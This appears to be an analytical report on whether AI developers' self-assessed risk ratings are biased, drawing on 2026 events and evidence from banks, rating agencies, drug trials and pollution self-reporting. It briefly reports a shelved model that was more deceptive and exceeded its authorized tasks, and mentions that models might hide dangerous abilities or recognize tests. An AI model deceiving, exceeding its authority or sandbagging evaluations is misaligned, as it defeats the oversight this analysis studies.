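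The new rating came a week after Anthropic announced that it had met its own AI-research threshold. Both companies may have seen the same real acceleration. OpenAI may also have found it easier to report a High rating once a rival had made a similar admission.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from those included only for information. The July card did not make this distinction for self-improvement.

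### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also held back a model because of its own test results. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

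This is good evidence that OpenAI does not always interpret its tests in favor of a launch. The decision was also embarrassing, because OpenAI had announced only weeks earlier that Astra was its most aligned model. However, the decision concerned the model's behavior, not whether it had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers would probably have noticed that it was deceptive and exceeded its instructions. They would be much less likely to notice that a model was speeding up OpenAI's own research.

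OpenAI's releases were also close together. On 26 October the company published a system card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, titled *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks later. In November it said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

### Three fired safety researchers

Staff may be the only people who know that a colleague disputed a rating. Under the framework, any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about a possible violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. These rights are useful only if employees feel able to use them.

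On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

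Both accounts could be partly true. An AI developer has to protect its secrets, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The accounts do not establish what the researchers shared or whether it concerned a model's rating, so the firings are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people who dispute its ratings.

They could still discourage other staff, even if OpenAI acted for the reasons it gave. An employee who is unsure what may be shared with an outside evaluator will probably share less. At Boeing, employees who knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS apparently never told the FAA. An evaluator that relies on a company's staff for information could miss a problem for the same reason.

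### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

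In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (here meaning AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International.

These statements may describe different periods. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Carbon nine points above Argon on its index. If Kavukcuoglu was thinking of these newer models, AI's contribution could have grown since the October report.

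Both statements could also be true of the same period, if AI accounted for much of the recent gains but only made up for a growing scarcity of good ideas. Anthropic's July wording excludes that situation.

A less charitable reading is that the occasion influenced each statement. A report of steady progress reassures people who worry about losing control of AI, while an interview about new products is a chance to impress customers and investors. The public evidence can't show whether these incentives affected either statement.

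The October evidence also left room for judgment. Google reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, but that figure doesn't measure how fast people work. An engineer who spends ten minutes steering a change that used to take a day still counts as involved. Google also attributed the one above-trend result to causes other than AI, an explanation outsiders cannot check. It could make its two accounts easier to compare by publishing its index scores for Carbon and Neon, with an estimate of how much AI contributed to each.

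## Conditions under which self-assessment was biased, and where it was not

AI developers have only a few years' record of judging whether they have crossed their own risk thresholds, and outsiders can rarely check those judgments. The six older industries offer more evidence on when firms under-report, though its quality varies a lot.

| Condition | Banks | Company accounts | Drug trials | Pollution | Aircraft (737 MAX) | Food ingredients |
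|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a low estimate | Less capital to hold | Higher bonus, or less attention from a regulator | Approval and more prescriptions | Cheaper controls, no closure | One sensor instead of two, less pilot training | Sale without FDA approval |
| Room for discretion | Wide, within approved models | Wide | Wide in design and write-up | Narrow for a monitor reading, wider for a calculation | Wide | Very wide |
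| How soon errors show | Trading: next day; loans: years | One to several years | Often years | At once, if an outsider measures | After a crash | Quickly for sudden illness, hardly ever for slow harm |
| Independent measurement | Little | Little | Little, since the sponsor collects the data | Often possible | None before approval | Almost none |
| Penalty | Higher multiplier, loss of model approval | Later correction, sometimes lawsuits | Up to $3 billion, years later | From nothing to $4.3 billion | Severe, but only after two crashes | Recall and lawsuits, if someone traces the harm |
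| Who pays the checker | The supervisor is a public body | The company pays its auditor | The sponsor pays the researchers; the FDA reviews | In Gujarat, the plant | Boeing, for staff acting for the FAA | The company |
| Evidence of bias | Strong for loans, moderate for trading | Moderate | Strong for journal articles | Strong in Gujarat and at Volkswagen, weak for methane | Detailed, but one case | Weak |

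The table can't show which conditions cause bias because it covers only six industries and several conditions tend to occur together. The food ingredient industry, for instance, combines wide discretion, slow outcomes and panels that the company pays, so comparing it with banking can't separate the effects of the three. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because they hold most other things constant.

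### Conditions that vary within a study

The clearest condition for bias is whether the firm benefits from a low estimate. German banks' default estimates for the same company were 29% lower, on average, where the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold. Incentives also explain the direction of the errors better than general optimism does. Managers above their bonus cap and companies seeking import protection reported less profit, whereas optimism would have led them to overstate it.

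Firms that were short of capital gave lower risk estimates in studies of German lenders, American loan syndicates, trading desks and insurers. In most of these settings, poor forecasting could have caused both the low estimates and the shortage. The syndicate study is the best evidence against this explanation, because it followed the same banks as their capital changed.

How close a firm is to a penalty also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. Under-reporting seemed to be worse at the few trading banks already in the yellow zone and at insurers close to regulatory intervention.

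The evidence on whether discretion increases bias is mixed. Banks short of capital gave especially low risk estimates for private companies, about which outsiders know little. But German banks allowed to estimate more of the formula's inputs did not consistently show a larger bias in their default estimates.

The evidence on how slow outcomes and the overall size of the penalty affect bias comes mostly from comparisons between industries, and it is mixed. Weak banks seem to have understated both trading risk, where losses appear the next day, and loan risk, where defaults take years. Volkswagen cheated despite risking billions in penalties, perhaps because it thought detection was unlikely.

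### Rating agencies and the issuers who pay them

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence on the effect of who pays the checker, but it changed the fee and added repeat measurements at the same time. Credit rating agencies are a second case. Before the financial crisis they rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lower tranches absorb losses first, so the top one can earn the highest rating, AAA. The issuer pays for the rating and profits from a larger AAA tranche, because investors accept a lower return on it.

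Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its own main model did. In their 2009 draft, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche. For the fifth of deals that looked worst in the model, the agency raised the AAA share from the model's 42.6% of the deal to 69.4%. For the fifth that looked best, it added essentially nothing.

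Adjustments can be legitimate when analysts know something the model leaves out, but neither the CDO manager's experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's own published limit on default risk for that grade, and most of the others met only the limit for AA.

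None of this proves that analysts knowingly inflated ratings. Griffin and Tang note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Analysts who wanted to keep a client could have found reasons for a generous adjustment without writing down that they were doing so.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, come closer to isolating the effect of the incentive by comparing two departments with different financial incentives at the same agency. The ratings department, which rated new deals, made more favorable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards. Changes in the loan pool and the time between the two reports did not explain the gap. Again, the deals with more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

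Hiring a second rating agency did not remove the bias. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, investors paid more for CDOs with two ratings, but AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Each agency also adjusted its results upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Evaluators competing for a client's fees may push each other toward the answer the client wants.

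### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Some industries try to control their members without a regulator. American chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1989, after accidents such as the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress each year, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside verification of these reports and had never expelled a member for falling short.

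*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the program with emissions data for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, though this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They found no sign that the program had helped its members improve faster.

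The study measured emissions, so it does not show whether members' progress reports were accurate. The companies also reported their own emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have done so more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Still, the results are a reason not to treat membership as evidence of good performance.

King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute covered fewer companies than the program, those companies faced less competition, and a strong regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. From this contrast, they suggest that self-regulation may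 need penalties from "informed outsiders".

The chemical industry later replaced its old codes and added a security program with third-party verification, according to its reply quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when American industrial facilities kept a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

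### Companies that disclosed their own violations

The promise in that study came from the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy, which offers some of the best evidence of self-reporting that worked. Under the policy, a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and prevents a repeat can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The EPA may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. In effect, it puts into practice Kaplow and Shavell's scheme for offenders who confess.

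Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. In their 2008 working paper, which gives more detail, they matched 688 facilities that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry with the same recent record of inspections and violations. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer unusual releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, than expected from the matched facilities. Inspections fell by 17%.

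Unusual releases fell 23% at facilities with clean records, the only group that clearly improved. Facilities with recent violations showed no significant change, and inspectors did not visit them significantly less often. So regulators seem to have eased scrutiny roughly where it was warranted.

However, the facilities reported these releases themselves. A facility that expects fewer inspections might report fewer releases, which would look like an improvement. Matching also can't remove every difference between companies that choose to disclose and those that don't. For example, a company may disclose just as new managers start taking pollution seriously.

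Many disclosures concern minor matters. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 disclosures a year through the EPA's online system, more than half of them under a law that mainly requires companies to report the chemicals they hold and release. According to the National Law Review, the EPA's inspector general later found that the agency lacked adequate controls for spotting serious problems, such as criminal conduct, among the online disclosures. The program is evidence that companies will admit some violations, but not that they admit the worst ones.

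### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has a similar arrangement for individuals. In 1975 the FAA launched a program that invites pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report mistakes and near misses. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

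People in aviation widely regard the program as a success, and it has collected a very large number of reports. But the formal evidence that it works is weak. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of how well it worked. The number of reports doesn't measure how many mistakes went unreported. Pilots also have a reason to describe a mistake as unintentional, because the waiver covers only unintentional mistakes.

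Both programs differ from the biased cases in what people report and what they gain by it. An inspector or a radar record can often confirm a missing permit or a descent to the wrong altitude, whereas a default probability leaves much more room for judgment. Pilots and companies also get leniency for admitting a problem, while a bank that raises its default estimate has to find more capital. Leniency is valuable only if they might otherwise be caught, so these programs probably depend on inspections as well. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), an earlier version of their study, companies were more likely to disclose when they feared discovery.

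Pilots in the program can also report a problem without first raising it inside their company, unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

Firms sometimes assessed their own risk accurately or cautiously without being promised leniency. Examples are German banks' default estimates that did not yet determine capital requirements, trading banks' loss forecasts outside the crisis, and American banks' loan-loss provisions in 2020. In each case, the banks gained less than usual from a low estimate or lost less from a high one.

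### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

The table does not show that most firms under-report, because researchers tend to study industries where they already suspect bias, and journals prefer to publish studies that find it. Suppose firms under-report in 20 of 100 industries, and researchers study 20 industries, 10 of which have the bias. Their tests detect it in eight of those 10 and wrongly find it in 5% of the unbiased industries. If journals publish every study that finds bias but only a third of the rest, about 69% of the published studies will report bias, although only 20% of industries have it.

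Investigations after disasters, such as those of Boeing and JPMorgan, are even more selective. Similar files at companies where nothing went wrong might contain as many worrying messages, or far fewer.

Selection can also hide bias, because researchers need a second record to check a firm's estimate against, and firms are probably more careful where one exists. King and Lenox studied one of the country's most closely measured industries and wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. Food ingredients have the weakest evidence of bias in the table, partly because they lack such a record.

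Journals' preference for positive results may also be weaker in some fields. Toffel and Short's review found that most studies of self-regulation report little connection with measurable improvement, so journals do publish null results in that field. But those results reflect badly on industry, which may make them easier to publish than a study that finds no bias in banks' risk estimates.

Comparisons within a study are less exposed to these problems. A researcher who suspects German banks of underestimating risk may choose to study them, but that choice does not cause the same banks to give lower estimates on the loans where a low estimate saves capital. Journals could still favor the studies that happened to find the largest gaps, so the size of an effect is less certain than its direction.

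The studies of antidepressant trials and of Gujarat's plants each covered every case in a defined group, so their rates apply to those groups but not to drug companies or factories in general. The finance chiefs' guess about misleading profits covers far more firms but is only an opinion. To find a true base rate, researchers would have to take independent measurements at a random sample of firms in many industries, including ones nobody suspects.

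## What the evidence predicts for AI developers

AI developers have at least as much discretion as the firms in the older cases, and outsiders are less likely to catch their errors. But the most important condition is that a firm gains from a low estimate, and developers meet it only partly because they also sell powerful models. The older evidence therefore predicts more bias in some of their judgments than in others.

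### How well developers fit the conditions

Developers choose the tests, the thresholds and the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could avoid much of the vagueness. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Among banks, wider discretion did not consistently go with more bias, but it does make bias harder to prove.

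Developers also have almost no catastrophes to check their risk estimates against, and a few years without one is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Capability ratings are easier to check once a model is on sale, except ratings of how much the model speeds up its developer's own research. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might hide dangerous abilities during tests. A model might learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to program its cars to do so.

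Outside reviewers mostly work on terms the developer has agreed to. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks mainly covered particular models and safeguards. They saw little evidence that anyone checked whether companies followed their own frameworks. Access has improved since then, though developers still grant it voluntarily. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

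Large sums depend on when a developer releases a model. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes a race for market share and warns that developers may be unable to pay for the worst harm they could cause. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has too little reason to spend $10 billion on prevention. Trout also expects founders to be overconfident, which could lower their risk estimates without any intent to mislead. He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

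A high risk rating doesn't always delay a release for long. OpenAI sold a model two days after announcing the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, and Anthropic can keep developing models after crossing its AI-research threshold. In such cases, a developer gains less from a low rating than a German bank gained from a low default estimate.

### Reasons to report more danger

An AI developer can attract customers by announcing that its model is dangerously good at hacking, because customers can use the same skill to find flaws in their own software. A bank has no such reason to announce that its borrowers are likely to default.

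Such warnings may also attract investors and political support. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the best American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. In an Associated Press story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares, and that the large developers could use safety to keep out smaller rivals. He was guessing at their motives, and a warning can be sincere even if the company profits from it.

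Many employees care about the risk for its own sake. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly that month and called for a pause in development. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Employees like these make a known danger harder to hide. But if the most worried people leave, those who write the next assessment will be less worried on average.

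Securities law discourages a company that sells shares from hiding risks in its prospectus. But because the law is meant to protect investors, it works best for dangers that would also reduce the value of the shares.

### Capability claims and safeguard claims

A developer usually wants to say that its model is very capable and that its safeguards work very well, so the likely direction of bias in its risk estimates depends on which claim it is making.

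| What the developer is judging | Likely bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A useful but dangerous ability, when the model can still go on sale | Little, or toward overstatement | Customers want the ability |
| An ability that would block or delay release | Toward understatement | A high rating costs sales |
| AI's effect on the developer's own research | Depends on the audience | Regulators may worry, but investors may be impressed |
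| How well the safeguards work | Toward overstatement | Good safeguards justify release |

Drug companies had similar incentives to exaggerate benefits and play down harms. In a drug trial these are separate outcomes, but an AI model's hacking ability is both a benefit and a danger. A developer that admits to a dangerous ability may therefore still be too optimistic about its safeguards.

### Five predictions and the 2026 record

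These incentives lead to five predictions that outsiders could test. So few developers publish detailed rulings that one year's record can only be suggestive.

#### Rulings cluster just below thresholds

If developers lower their estimates to stay under a threshold, many of those estimates should fall just below it. In August, Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was just under the threshold of two. OpenAI rated a model below High for self-improvement, then rated a successor High eleven weeks later.

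Two cases are too few to show a cluster, and both have an innocent explanation. An ability that grows gradually has to pass through the range just below a threshold, and a developer that reports every few months will often find it there. Honest experts may also disagree, since METR found that much of Anthropic's unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bias would be easier to see if an ability grew steadily for a year while the developer kept ruling that it was just below the threshold, but Anthropic announced a crossing within three months. A proper test would need a numerical estimate, with a range, for every ruling.

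#### Definitions change as models approach them

The 2026 record fits this prediction best. Anthropic changed the wording of its AI-research threshold twice in five months, and the second change made the threshold harder to meet. Its August report also lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that seemed to weaken between versions of the frameworks without clear justification.

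But developers also learn what a threshold should mean as their models get close to it, so an honest developer might revise its definitions at that point too. Outsiders could separate the two explanations by counting how often revisions make a threshold harder to meet and how often easier, but there have been too few revisions for that so far.

#### Rulings become more lenient under strain

American banks gave lower estimates of default risk when their own capital fell. If AI developers behave the same way, they will judge their own risk more leniently when they are short of money or falling behind a rival.

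AI developers' decisions in 2026 don't show them favoring low risk estimates when these pay, though nobody has measured the pressure on each company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from misaligned AI "very low" in October 2025. Anthropic kept that rating until August 2026, then raised it as a share sale approached. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

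Competition seems to have affected what developers promise more than how they rate their models. Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's framework both make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues warn that when developers measure their risk relative to their competitors', standards can weaken across the industry. A developer could then estimate its risk honestly and still do less to reduce it.

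#### Safeguards are worse than stated

If the table is right, outsiders should find more exaggeration in developers' claims about safeguards than in their claims about abilities that customers want. Two findings about Anthropic fit this prediction. Unpublished examples made its monitoring look weaker to Jurkovic and colleagues, and the company missed a gap in its weapons filters for eleven months. OpenAI, meanwhile, chose the stricter rating for its model's hacking ability.

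That is some support, but Anthropic itself reported the gap in its filters. In a better test, outsiders would attack several developers' safeguards and compare their success rates with the rates the developers published.

#### Reviewers find too little caution more often than too much

If self-assessments lean low, reviewers with good access should usually find more risk, or more uncertainty, than the company reported. METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports fit this prediction, since METR mainly criticized weak evidence or overly reassuring wording. The support is modest because safety reviewers look for overconfidence and have less reason to point out excessive caution.

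### How far to discount a "not crossed" ruling

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Out of 100 such models, 20 have crossed it and 80 have not. Assume for now that developers never report a crossing that didn't happen.

A developer that misses half of real crossings will rule "not crossed" 90 times and be wrong 10 times, so each ruling has an 11% chance of being wrong. A developer that misses a tenth will make 82 such rulings and be wrong twice, or 2.4% of the time. In general, the chance that a model has crossed despite the ruling is

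p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

where p is the chance of a crossing before the ruling, m the share of real crossings the developer misses, and f the share of uncrossed models it wrongly reports as crossed.

The same ruling is much less reassuring when a model is close to the threshold. If p is 50%, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, given the ruling, is 33% for the developer that misses half of crossings and 9% for the one that misses a tenth.

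A reviewer can reduce the doubt, but how much depends on the reviewer's access. Suppose a reviewer checks the first developer's 90 rulings, ten of which are wrong, and never disputes a correct one. If it catches seven of the errors, the chance that a ruling it endorses is wrong falls from 11% to 3.6%. If it sees only what the developer chooses to share and catches two, the chance falls only to 9%.

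#### Admissions against interest

An admission can be stronger evidence of a crossing when the developer is reluctant to make one. Suppose the developer that misses half of real crossings also reports a crossing for 1% of uncrossed models. In 100 cases, 20 of them real crossings, it will correctly report 10 crossings and wrongly report 0.8 on average, so its admissions are right 93% of the time. A more cautious developer might catch 90% of real crossings but also report one for 10% of uncrossed models. It would correctly report 18 crossings and wrongly report 8, so its admissions would be right 69% of the time, though its "not crossed" rulings would be more reliable than the reluctant developer's.

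This holds only if the admission is against the developer's interest. A developer that gains from sounding powerful might report a crossing for 30% of the models that had not crossed the threshold. Even if it also reported 90% of real crossings, only 43% of its announcements would be correct. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's November announcement was against its interest, because it could have both alarmed regulators and impressed investors. Nobody knows any developer's true error rates, so these figures are only illustrative.

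### What SB 53 and the EU code let outsiders check

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Many doubtful rulings that a model has not crossed a risk threshold would probably be exempt.

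Outsiders can therefore compare what a company did with what it promised, but they can't verify the risk estimate itself. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small: if delaying a launch costs a developer $10 million a day, a $1 million fine equals the cost of less than two and a half hours of delay.

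In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can examine them. They must also have someone assess their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can choose who does this, so it could be their own staff.

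California's approach follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called the approach "trust but verify" and recommended public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. They did not endorse any particular bill.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments know enough to write detailed rules. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write this one, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, now works at OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses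 both moves and states that they came after the work.

A committee of British MPs wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which AI risks are acceptable, whereas SB 53 leaves much of that judgment to the company. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also published in November, lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of any power to stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, which the committee says does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree. On 30 November, the committee's chair wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the prime minister had taken up many of the report's principles.

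### Does the comparison with banks and drugs hold?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

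Gyges is right that METR has less authority than a bank supervisor, which can withdraw approval of a risk model, while METR can mainly publish its findings. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. Authority was also not enough in banking, since German supervisors approved the models that underestimated defaults.

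Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but an AI catastrophe could be irreversible. Although that risk is a good reason not to rely on backtesting, it doesn't make biased estimates less likely, because a developer's incentives and discretion stay the same.

The comparison with drug trials also has limits. Unlike a drug company, which has to state in advance the main outcome its trial will measure, an AI developer can revise a threshold while its models are approaching it. American law doesn't require a regulator to approve a model before release. These differences would make bias more likely in AI. But because a model's danger can help sell it, the older cases are a better guide to developers' claims about safeguards than to their ratings of hacking ability.

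Even where the comparison holds, it only weakly supports relying on outside evaluators. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says such checks have repeatedly shown their limits in finance and aviation. She wants common measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House that OpenAI supports, would require developers to let in outside evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. If developers paid for that body and could choose a more lenient one, it would face the same pressure as the credit rating agencies did.
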